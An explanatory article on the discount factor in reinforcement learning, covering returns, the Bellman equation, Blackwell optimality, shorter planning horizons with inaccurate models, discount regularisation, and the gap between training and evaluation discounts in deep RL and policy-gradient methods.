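# The discount factor as an adjustable training setting in reinforcement learning

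## What the discount factor does in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical feedback, called rewards, on the consequences of its actions, without being told the right action for each situation. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

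Textbooks usually list the discount factor, γ, as part of the task, but practitioners often treat it as a setting of the training algorithm that they can lower, raise or even learn during training. This leaves open whether a trained agent prefers outcomes according to the time horizon that γ sets. The agent might rank outcomes by that horizon, in which case it would keep the horizon if someone offered to change it. Or the horizon might be only a means to a good score on some other measure.

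### Agents, rewards and returns

The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), divides the interaction into steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later the environment returns a number, called the reward, and a new state. In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A robot learning to walk might get a reward at every step in proportion to its forward motion. Some tasks are divided into episodes, such as single games, and start afresh after each one. Others, such as controlling an industrial process, have no natural end.

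The chapter's title is the formal name for this setup. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. "Finite" means that there are finitely many states, actions and rewards.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, usually a neural network in current systems. Learning changes the policy so that it collects more reward over the long run, which can mean accepting less at first. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone serving as a flying base station for wireless users. When its battery is low, the drone earns the most immediate reward by hovering over the densest cluster of users, but then it loses power and fails the mission. If it leaves to recharge, it earns less now but can earn more later.

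Comparing two such courses takes a single number for a whole stream of rewards. That number is the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The reward that directly follows the current action counts in full. The next reward is multiplied by γ, and a reward k steps after the first is multiplied by γᵏ.

One reason to discount rewards is that the total can be infinite when a task never ends. Without discounting, an agent that earns 1 point per step forever and an agent that earns 2 both have infinite totals, so we can't tell from the totals which policy is better. With γ below 1, the first agent's return is 1/(1−γ) and the second's is twice that, so at γ = 0.9 they are 10 and 20. If every episode ends, the undiscounted sum is finite and γ can be 1.

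The discount factor, γ, can change what an agent learns. One of Sutton and Barto's exercises describes a robot that gets a reward of +1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement. Escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both give a return of 1, so the robot has no incentive to escape faster. Any γ strictly between 0 and 1 would make the quicker escape worth more.

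### Why value updates converge

A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Many algorithms learn one with a separate neural network, called the critic. They can do so because the return equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step.

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Averaging over everything that can happen next gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

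v(s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv(s′)]

The sum runs over all actions a, next states s′ and rewards r. The policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and the environment then produces s′ and r with probability p(s′, r | s, a). The value of a state is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average.

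An algorithm can use this equation as an update. It starts from arbitrary guesses, computes the right-hand side from them, and stores the results as new guesses. For example, if a single state gives 1 point per step forever, γ = 0.9 and the first guess is 0, the next guesses are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. They approach the true value of 10, and each error is nine tenths of the previous one. With γ = 1, the guesses are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and they increase without limit.

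In general, if two sets of guesses differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after an update, because the reward terms are the same in each and the rest is γ times an average of guesses. Such an update is called a contraction. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, their review of the case for and against discounting, that repeating it leads to the same solution from any starting point. They add that the corresponding update for average reward, which has no γ, is not guaranteed to do so.

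The share of the error that each update is guaranteed to remove shrinks as γ rises, from a tenth at γ = 0.9 to a thousandth at γ = 0.999.

### The effective horizon

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. It equals the sum of all the weights in the return. If rewards counted in full but an outside event ended the episode with probability 1−γ at every step, the expected total reward would equal the discounted return, and the episode would last 1/(1−γ) steps on average.

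| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 30 steps ahead | Updates that guarantee a hundredfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.042 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.74 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.97 | 4,603 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight keeps shrinking. A reward one horizon away has a weight of about 0.35, and a reward three horizons away has a weight of around 0.05. The discount factor's scale is easy to misread because small increases near 1 can lengthen the horizon a lot. Raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times longer, as does raising it from 0.9 to 0.99.

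### One point now or ten points later

Suppose an agent can either take 1 point now, which ends the episode, or go 30 steps without reward and then receive 10 points. The return is 1 for the first option, whatever the discount factor γ, and 10γ³⁰ for the second.

At γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.042 = 0.42, so taking the single point is optimal. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 7.4, so waiting is much better. The rewards and probabilities in the environment are the same in both cases, so changing γ alone changes the best policy.

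Under the Bellman equation, the state just before the ten-point payoff has a value of 10. At γ = 0.9, each earlier state is worth 0.9 times the one after it, so the values going backward are 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on, down to 0.42 at the starting state. An algorithm that begins with all guesses at zero and updates every state once per round needs 30 rounds before any of the payoff shows up at the choice. Until then, the single point looks better whatever the discount factor is.

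### Training discount and evaluation discount

The symbol γ can refer to two different numbers. The training discount is used in the learning algorithm, and the evaluation discount is used in the measure for judging the finished agent. In *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Denis (2019) uses one symbol for the γ that produced a policy and another for the γ used to evaluate it.

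In the example, an agent trained at γ = 0.9 takes the single point. With an evaluation discount of 1, it scores 1 out of a possible 10. More training will not help, because the agent has already found the optimal behaviour for γ = 0.9. With an evaluation discount of 0.9, the same behaviour is optimal, and the agent trained at 0.99, which waits for the larger reward, scores 0.42 instead of 1.

In research, the return an algorithm is trained to maximise often differs from the measure used to evaluate it. Dewanto and Gallagher note that experimenters typically report the average undiscounted total reward over the last several episodes, even when the algorithm maximised a discounted return. Researchers disagree about whether γ is still part of the task in such cases. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, observe that γ is a natural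 choice in some applications, while in others people introduce it to help the algorithm, for instance to make the learning converge.

### Blackwell optimality

In the example, the two options tie when 10γ³⁰ = 1, which gives γ = 0.1^(1/30), or about 0.926. As γ rises past that value, the optimal choice switches from taking the point to waiting, and it stays there up to γ = 1.

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. The statistician David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962. In this example, waiting is the Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted return is also Blackwell-optimal. Here it is 0.926. The condition fails at the threshold itself, because both options are optimal there and only waiting is Blackwell-optimal.

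They prove that every finite MDP has such a threshold, building on an older argument. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or crosses zero only finitely many times. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, so there is a last crossing below 1, and no ranking changes beyond it. In the example, the difference is 10γ³⁰ − 1, which crosses zero once. Larger problems can have several crossings, and the same policy can be optimal on two separate intervals of γ with another policy optimal in between.

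Average reward per step, a seemingly simpler criterion that needs no discount, ignores anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. If the example's episode ends and nothing follows, both options average zero over an endless future, so the criterion cannot separate them. Blackwell optimality can separate them, and it also ranks 10 points after 30 steps above 10 points after 31, although their undiscounted totals are equal.

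Because of the threshold, a range of training discounts produces the same behaviour if the algorithm finds the optimum. Agents trained to the optimum at γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.999 both wait for the ten points, so nobody could tell from that behaviour which γ was used. The difference would show only in another environment, with a longer wait or a smaller prize.

The threshold depends on the details of the task, and in general nobody knows it in advance. If the later prize is 2 points instead of 10, the threshold rises from 0.926 to 0.977. Denis studies a continuing version of the choice, in which an agent can stay put for a tiny reward ε at every step or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 at every step. Staying is better whenever ε is larger than γ^H, so the threshold is ε^(1/H). With ε = 0.1, the threshold is again 0.926 for H = 30, but it rises to 0.992 for H = 300 and 0.9992 for H = 3,000.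 As the distance grows, the range of values of γ high enough to make walking the better choice shrinks towards nothing, and a search over the usual candidates around 0.9 would miss it. Denis calls every γ below the threshold myopic, though the word usually refers only to a γ at or near 0.

Setting γ extremely close to 1 to be safe takes more computation. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies the thresholds for two-player games, of which an ordinary MDP is the one-player case. It cites earlier constructions with n states and random transitions in which the effective horizon at the threshold is on the order of 2 to the power n/3, or about a million steps for 60 states. Those constructions are worst cases, but the added computation is not limited to them. When the rules of the game are known, the known bound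 for one standard method grows in proportion to the effective horizon. Some methods that have to learn from samples have bounds that grow with its cube, so going from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies those bounds by a thousand.

In a small experiment, Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, on a navigation task called GridNav-25 with a range of discount factors. The threshold was about 0.83, an effective horizon of only six steps. Lower discount factors led to worse policies, and higher ones slowed learning. A discount factor near the threshold reached the best average reward, or close to it, faster than one near 1. This was a toy task, and they could identify the ideal setting only because they could try all the values and compare.

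### Starting short and lengthening the horizon

Learning is faster with a low γ, but a high γ better reflects long-term goals, so an obvious idea is to start low and increase γ later. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) trace this advice to the 1990s in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. They write that discounts below 1 often give better results, especially early in learning, even when the goal is clearly long-term. In practice, it can be better to begin with a myopic setting such as γ = 0 and raise it repeatedly once learning is somewhat successful.

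*Adaptive Critic Designs* (Prokhorov and Wunsch, 1997), a paper on neural networks for control, includes an experiment on a physical ball-and-beam system, in which a motor tilts a beam to hold a ball at a chosen spot. Prokhorov and Wunsch alternated between training a controller network and a critic network, which learned how the expected future cost changes with the state. They changed the discount factor from one critic cycle to the next, ending at 0.9 in the third, by which time they usually had an acceptable controller. The controller then worked on the physical system for three target positions not used in training.

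The Bellman equation suggests why starting at γ = 0 and raising it later should help. The critic's training target is the next reward plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next state, and early in training that estimate is worthless. At γ = 0, the critic learns from the reward alone. Each later increase in γ gives more weight to estimates from a critic that has already had some training. The 1997 experiment does not test this explanation, because Prokhorov and Wunsch compared their controller with a conventional neural controller, not with the same design at a fixed discount.

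## Planning with a shorter horizon when the model is inaccurate

Besides speeding up learning, lowering γ can help when an agent plans with a model estimated from limited data. A policy computed with a short horizon can then perform better over the long run than one computed with a long horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this as overfitting, since a long horizon increases the risk of choosing a policy that fits the model's errors instead of the real environment.

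Suppose an agent can either take 20 points now, which ends the episode, or gamble. The gamble pays nothing at first. It has a one in ten chance of leading to a state that pays 1 point per step forever, and otherwise the episode ends. At an evaluation discount of 0.99, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 points, so the agent should take the 20. But the agent doesn't know the true chance, and estimates it as one half because one of the two gambles in its data paid off. Planning at γ = 0.99, it values the gamble at 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 points and gambles. Planning at γ = 0.9, it values the gamble at 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 points and takes the 20.

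The lower γ shrinks the distant payoff, which also shrinks the effect of the error in the odds. But lowering γ can also make the plan worse. If the true chance were one half, the agent would lose 29.5 points by planning at γ = 0.9.

### Planning loss

Jiang and colleagues study certainty-equivalence planning. The algorithm counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the optimal policy for the resulting model. It does not account for uncertainty in these estimates.

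The evaluation discount, γ_eval, is part of the problem and stays fixed. The training discount, γ, which Jiang and colleagues call the guidance discount factor, can take any value up to γ_eval. They define the planning loss as the largest difference, over all starting states, between the value of the truly optimal policy and the value of the policy computed with γ. Both values are calculated in the real environment at γ_eval.

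Planning with γ = γ_eval causes no loss if the model is perfect, so the only reason to use a lower γ is to save computation. The γ that minimises the loss can be well below γ_eval when the model is estimated.

### How γ limits the choice of policies

In supervised learning, a program fits a rule to labelled examples. If it can choose among a huge number of rules, it will probably find one that fits chance patterns in its sample and does badly on new cases. The usual remedy is to allow fewer rules when data are scarce. Theorem 1 of Jiang and colleagues shows that γ plays a similar role in planning.

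Fix the states, actions and rewards, and let the transition probabilities be anything at all. Some policies are optimal for at least one choice of probabilities. The theorem describes how the set of these policies depends on γ:

- At γ = 0 the set contains exactly one policy, as long as each state has a single best-paying action. Only the next reward counts, so the transitions make no difference.
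- Raising γ never removes a policy from the set.
- For some γ below 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. This requires that some states offer a better top reward than others.

There are |A|^|S| policies in total, so Jiang and colleagues describe the last figure as almost all of them. For 10 states and 2 actions, the guaranteed number is 256 out of 1,024.

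The proof of the second claim uses a slower version of the environment. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 for some set of transition probabilities. In the slower version, the agent stays where it is with probability about 0.91 at every step and otherwise moves as before. Each policy's value there at γ = 0.99 is exactly ten times its value in the original environment at γ = 0.9, so the same policy is optimal.

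The proof of the third claim starts with a policy and constructs an environment in which that policy is optimal. The policy's action leads permanently to the highest-reward state, and any other action leads permanently to a lower-reward state. If γ is high enough, this permanent difference outweighs the reward from the first step. The exponent is |S|−2 because the construction has to fix the action in two of the states.

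The theorem doesn't specify how quickly the set grows in between. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated this for random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. They drew transition probabilities until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The count grew gradually with γ, and their fitted curve rises from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. Random draws will rarely produce environments as contrived as the one in the proof, so the count covers the optimal policies that commonly turn up rather than all possible ones.

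### A bound whose two terms pull in opposite directions

Theorem 2 turns the count into a limit on the planning loss. It assumes that the rewards are known and lie between 0 and R_max, and that the data contain n samples of every action in every state. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ R_max (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n]

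where |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ.

The first term accounts for the loss from planning with the wrong horizon. It equals R_max times the difference between the effective horizons at γ_eval and at γ, so it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term accounts for the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it rises with γ and falls with n.

The table gives the bound for 10 states, 2 actions, γ_eval = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.05. It uses |Π| = 1 at γ = 0 and the maximum, 1,024, for every other γ.

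| γ | First term | Bound, n = 10 | Bound, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 100.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 104.6 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| 0.8 | 95 | 136.3 | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 255.0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 740 | 100.9 | 82.1 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 16,502 | 522 | 52.2 |

The lowest entry is at γ = 0 in the first column, 0.9 in the second and 0.99 in the third. A hundred times more data make the best horizon roughly ten times longer, until it reaches the evaluation horizon.

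The bound is nearly useless for predicting the actual loss. Values in this problem run from 0 to 100, so no policy can lose more than 100 points, yet with ten samples per action the bound exceeds 100 at every γ. Even with a million samples per action, it guarantees only that the loss is below about 52. Jiang and colleagues measured losses on one typical problem of this size, and all the losses they plotted, averaged over starting states, were between 0 and 5. The bound shows which way the best γ moves, but it can't be used to choose a value for γ.

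The bound also gives limited support to the explanation by policy count. The count is inside a logarithm and a square root, so going from 1 policy to 1,024 increases the second term by 43%, while going from γ = 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1−γ)² by 2,500. One power of 1/(1−γ) comes from values being larger over a longer horizon, so that the same error in a probability has a larger effect, and the other comes from errors building up along the planned path. Most of the trade-off in the table would remain even if every policy were available at every γ.

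Jiang and colleagues also prove a version for estimated rewards. It replaces the count with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise. In their simulations this measure rises with γ, but they leave a proof to later work.

### Tests on random problems and in tree search

To test the effect in practice, Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to 5 of the 10 states, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. For each problem, they generated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories), with ten random actions per trajectory. The smallest data sets had 50 transitions for 20 state-action pairs, an average of 2.5 each. They planned with eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and evaluated every policy in the true problem with γ = 0.99.

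The loss was U-shaped in γ. The best γ rose with the number of trajectories, from an average of 0.4 to 0.65, and it also rose in almost every individual problem. These values give an effective horizon of two or three steps, compared with an evaluation horizon of 100. In a companion test, as γ rose, the policy's score in the estimated model kept improving while its score in the true problem improved and then got worse, which is the typical pattern of overfitting.

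The γ values of 0.4 to 0.65 probably don't carry over to other tasks. When several values of γ tied, Jiang and colleagues picked one at random, which lowers the average below 0.99 even where 0.99 does just as well. Their random problems also suit short horizons, because each action can lead to as many as half of the states, so its effects are likely to fade within a few steps.

The finding that the best γ rises with the amount of data has stronger support. Arumugam and colleagues reproduced it. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) did too, for agents that face many related tasks in turn. They also mixed the estimated model with the average model of the related tasks. Giving this average more weight raised the best γ and lowered the loss, with no extra data from the task itself. So the best horizon depends on how accurate the model is, and the number of samples matters because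 it affects accuracy. This is one argument for schedules that raise γ as data accumulate.

A model can be inaccurate for reasons other than scarce data. In large problems, an agent may have a perfect simulator but too little time to explore it. Jiang and colleagues tested this on RockSample, a benchmark in which a simulated rover has to work out which rocks are worth collecting. They used UCT, a tree-search method that simulates many possible futures from the current state before each move. The length of these simulated futures, up to 20 steps, took the place of γ.

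Episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps, yet an intermediate search depth always gave the highest reward. The best depth grew as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. Deeper search spreads the same number of simulations over more possible futures, so it's less reliable as well as slower.

### Choosing γ by cross-validation

Because the best γ depends on the data, Jiang and colleagues suggested choosing it by cross-validation, as is standard for such settings in supervised learning. They split the recorded transitions at random into three parts. For each candidate γ, they estimated a model from two parts, computed a policy, and evaluated that policy at γ_eval in a second model estimated from the third part. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and kept the γ with the best average score.

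On random problems, no fixed γ was best at every data size. A γ of 0.99 did badly with few trajectories, and 0.3 did badly with many. Choosing γ by cross-validation came close to the best fixed value at every data size. This procedure uses the shorter horizon only for planning and still evaluates each policy at γ = 0.99. It selects γ = 0.6 only if the resulting policy scores best in that evaluation, and with more data it would select a different γ.

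Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method. The score on held-out data is a biased estimate, unlike the usual case in supervised learning, because the value of a policy is a nonlinear function of the estimated probabilities. A model built from a handful of transitions looks less random than the real environment, and a myopic policy can look good in it. Splitting the data also hurts most when data is scarce, which is when a lower γ should help.

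### Tetris with a rough value function

Jiang and colleagues credit Petrik and Scherrer's 2008 paper, *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, with first showing that a short horizon can reduce the loss when the model is inaccurate. The paper reported a surprising result in Tetris, where the natural discount factor is 1 because a cleared line counts the same whenever it comes. Petrik and Scherrer trained a player with approximate value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update but can store only a rough approximation of the values. Measured in undiscounted lines cleared per game, the player scored about 4,000 at γ = 1 and a little over 20,000 at γ between 0.84 and 0.88, compared with around 6,000 for the best earlier results from this family of methods.

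Petrik and Scherrer analysed the effect of an approximate value function rather than scarce data. They split the loss into a discount error, from using the wrong γ, and an approximation error, from the value function. Their bound on the discount error is the same as the first term in Jiang and colleagues' bound. Under their assumptions, the standard bound on the approximation error grows with the cube of the effective horizon, so a lower γ can reduce the total.

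They did not think this explanation was enough, because the standard error bounds are very loose when γ is near 1 and can overstate the true error a thousandfold at γ = 0.999. Their second explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. The board is 10 squares wide and a piece covers 4, so a line takes 2.5 pieces on average. Approximation errors enter at every step, so a shorter horizon removes more error than reward. That argument is plausible for Tetris, but it predicts an improvement only when the approximation is already poor, so it doesn't fully account for a fivefold gain either.

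### A lower γ as a penalty on large values

Regularisation means changing a learning method to keep it from fitting noise. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) use the term discount regularisation for training with a lower discount factor than the one used for evaluation. They derive an equivalent form of it for temporal-difference learning, the usual way to train a critic from samples without a model.

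After a step from state s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm changes its estimate V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). A little algebra rewrites that error in terms of γ_eval:

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γ_eval) × [(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_evalV(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)V(s)]

The first three terms in the square brackets are the ordinary error at γ_eval, with rewards scaled up. The last term pulls the value estimate towards zero in proportion to the estimate's size. Gradient descent on an added penalty of λV(s)², with λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ), would produce the same pull. Training at the lower γ therefore gives exactly the same sequence of estimates as training at γ_eval with this penalty, larger rewards and a smaller learning rate. For γ_eval = 0.99, λ is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5.

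A penalty on squared values resembles L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared parameters of a network. The two penalties are the same if the critic is a simple table and the data cover all states equally. Otherwise they differ, because the algorithm penalises values only in the states it visits. Rarely visited states therefore get the least correction, even though their value estimates are the least reliable.

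Amit and colleagues tested when a lower γ helps, using 1,000 random 4 × 4 grid tasks. A lower γ helped most when there was little data and when the data covered the states evenly. It also helped more when the environment mixed slowly, meaning that the agent's starting point affected its position for a long time. A short run then shows only part of the environment, so the estimates vary more between samples. L2 regularisation gave similar gains in these tasks.

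They also trained simulated robots with TD3, a widely used method with a separate critic, and scored them by undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps of experience, values of γ around 0.99 were best. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better, though results varied widely between robots. L2 regularisation was sometimes better and sometimes worse than lowering γ. They recommend tuning γ separately for each environment and amount of data.

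Some algorithms need a correction before a lower γ can help. In *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon*, Ahn, Shim and Lee (2024) studied agents that learn from a few expert demonstrations and a larger record of worse behaviour, without interacting with the environment. They proved a trade-off much like that of Jiang and colleagues. But when they lowered γ in two existing algorithms, performance on a simulated hopping robot got worse. The algorithms compared a discounted forecast of the agent's behaviour with undiscounted expert data, and the mismatch grew as γ fell. After they corrected for this mismatch, tuning γ worked better than the explicit regularisation of earlier methods.

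### Uneven data

The uneven penalty has a counterpart in planning. *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) proves that lowering γ gives the same optimal policy as keeping γ_eval and changing the model. The change is that at every step, with fixed probability ε = (γ_eval − γ)/γ_eval, the next state is drawn from one probability distribution that is the same for all states and actions.

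The lottery is the same everywhere, so its expected value doesn't depend on what the agent does. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so we can drop this value. This leaves the original model with a discount of (1−ε)γ_eval, which is γ.

Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 produces the same policy as planning with 0.99 in a world where the agent's action has no effect on one step in eleven.

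This equivalence exposes a flaw in lowering γ, which gives the prior guess the same weight for every action when the weight should be smaller for actions with more data. A sensible way to combine data with a prior guess is to treat the guess as a fixed number of imaginary observations, say ten. An action with 10 real observations then gets half its estimate from the guess, and an action with 1,000 gets only 1%. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 instead gives the guess a weight of 9% for both actions, which is equivalent to one imaginary observation for the first and 100 for the second. Rathnam and colleagues describe this as stronger regularisation where there are more data, although the weight itself does not increase.

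*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, compared the options on three small benchmarks: the random 10-state problems of Jiang and colleagues, a grid task, and River Swim, in which an agent has to swim against a current to reach the larger of two rewards. Using a fixed number of imaginary observations led to clearly lower losses than lowering γ on the random problems and River Swim, and to similar losses on the grid task. In River Swim, a guess that reflected which action moves the agent left and which moves it right reduced losses further.

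They also derived a formula that sets the weight separately for each state and action, so there is nothing to tune. It came close to the best single setting or beat it, including in a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours. A version for learning without a model worked poorly and did worse than a single fixed setting.

Lowering γ is one of several ways to restrain a planner. Arumugam and colleagues kept γ at its full value but planned as if the agent would sometimes act at random, and got nearly a mirror image of the U-shaped curves. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they instead varied the size of the policy network. Larger networks kept scoring better in the learned model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the real simulator.

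### Problem structure and partial observability

The first term of Jiang and colleagues' bound is the same for every problem with a given γ_eval and R_max. At γ = 0 it is 99 out of 100 even if the agent's actions don't affect what happens next, although γ = 0 then loses nothing because planning ahead has no benefit.

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) derives a bound that takes this into account. The bound depends on how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state, and on how much the best achievable value varies between states. It also measures the horizon against the Blackwell discount factor instead of γ_eval, because planning with a perfect model and a γ above that threshold already gives the best policy. On random problems, the new bound was tighter than the old one in at least about 80% of cases. However, computing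 it requires the true model, so it too is useful for thinking about a problem but can't be used to set γ directly.

Lefebvre and Durand then studied agents that cannot see the full state. They took 10,000 random problems with 10 states each and merged the states into fewer and fewer distinguishable observations. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of observations fell. With a single observation, the agent cannot tell any states apart, and γ = 0 is enough.

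They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, adding noise to the agents' sensors. They trained ten agents for each combination of three noise levels and five values of γ from 0 to 0.98. Without noise, γ = 0.98 was best. With moderate noise, some lower values did better than 0.98, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task at any γ.

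## Training with one discount and scoring with another

In deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks for the policy and the value function, the training discount is also usually lower than the evaluation discount. This is common even when a simulator supplies far more data than in the cases above. The standard example is an agent that learns to play Atari 2600 games. Most researchers train such agents at γ = 0.99 but judge them by game score, which counts a point the same whenever the agent earns it.

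### Why 0.99 became the default

Training at γ = 1 would optimize the same undiscounted return used for scoring, but it works badly. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that Atari agents trained directly on undiscounted returns performed very poorly. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) confirms that discounting helps on tasks lasting up to 2,000 steps, even though the goal is the undiscounted total. It adds that clear demonstrations of harm from discounting had so far come from small problems with known solutions. In complex problems, nobody knows the best undiscounted score, so researchers can't measure how far short of it a discounted agent falls.

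*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) reports that 0.99 used to be the highest discount factor at which learning was stable on all Atari games. The researchers wanted a longer horizon because in some games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be several hundred steps apart. A reward 300 steps away has a weight of 0.05 at γ = 0.99 and 0.74 at γ = 0.999.

The instability comes from how a network generalises. With a reward of 10 ahead, two neighbouring states might have values of 10 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99, or 10 and 9.99 at γ = 0.999. Their screens look almost the same too, so when an update raises the estimate for one state, the estimate for the next state tends to rise with it. That next estimate is part of the training target, so the target rises too, and with γ near 1 discounting removes almost none of the rise.

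Pohlen and colleagues added the temporal consistency loss, which penalizes updates that change the network's estimate for the next state. They also compressed the values with a function that grows roughly like a square root at first, so a value of 1,000 becomes about 41. With both changes they could train at γ = 0.999. Without the penalty, the agent learned faster at first, but then its performance collapsed and the program often crashed with numerical errors.

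Their best agent beat an average human player on 40 of 42 games. It also learned from recordings of an expert player and used a larger network, which they justified with Jiang and colleagues' argument that a longer horizon needs a richer set of policies. Their component tests removed the penalty, the compression and the recordings in turn, but none returned γ to 0.99 while keeping everything else the same. The results therefore show that an agent can perform well with γ at 0.999, but not how much of the improvement came from the longer horizon.

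### The weight missing from the policy update

Actor-critic methods have another mismatch. These methods train a policy network, called the actor, with the help of a critic. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the actor's parameters so that the discounted return from the start of an episode rises fastest:

∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ∇ log π(Aₜ | Sₜ) ]

The sum runs over the steps t of an episode. The last factor is the change in parameters that makes the chosen action more likely, and Q is the expected discounted return after that action. Q discounts a reward at step 250 back to the decision at step 200, and the weight γᵗ discounts it from step 200 back to the start of the episode.

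At γ = 0.99 this weight is 0.13 at step 200 and 0.00004 at step 1,000. An agent trained this way would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode, though its score includes that part in full. In practice, programmers keep the discount inside Q and drop the weight. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found that all eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular code library omit it. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned the omission, and two misstated which gradient their update followed.

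Without the weight, the update is no longer the gradient of the discounted return, and it isn't the gradient of the undiscounted return. Nota and Thomas proved that it need not be the gradient of any function. Their example has two states. With probability p the agent moves from the first state to the second, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state it earns 1 point with probability q. The discounted return is γpq, so its derivative is γq with respect to p and γp with respect to q. Dropping the weight changes γp to p.

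If the update were the gradient of some function, the function's changes along any path that returns to its starting point would add up to zero. With γ = 0.5, one such path starts at p = q = 0.2, raises p to 0.8, raises q to 0.8, lowers p back to 0.2, and then lowers q back to 0.2. The changes calculated from the update are 0.06, 0.48, −0.24 and −0.12, which add up to 0.18, so the update is not the gradient of any function. It can still improve the agent. In this example it always raises both p and q, which increases the return.

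Another of Nota and Thomas's examples ends in the worst possible policy. The agent has to use the same probabilities in every state, as can happen when it can't tell states apart. Always choosing action A earns 1, then −2, then 100. Always choosing action B earns −1, then 2, then −100. With γ = 0, the update compares only immediate rewards. A is better by 2 in the first state and worse by 4 in the second, so without the weight the agent moves towards B, which earns a total of −99. The correct gradient leads to A both at γ = 0, where it ignores the second state, and at γ = 1, so the failure comes from mixing the two. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and note that longer tasks give similar failures with γ at 0.99 or higher.

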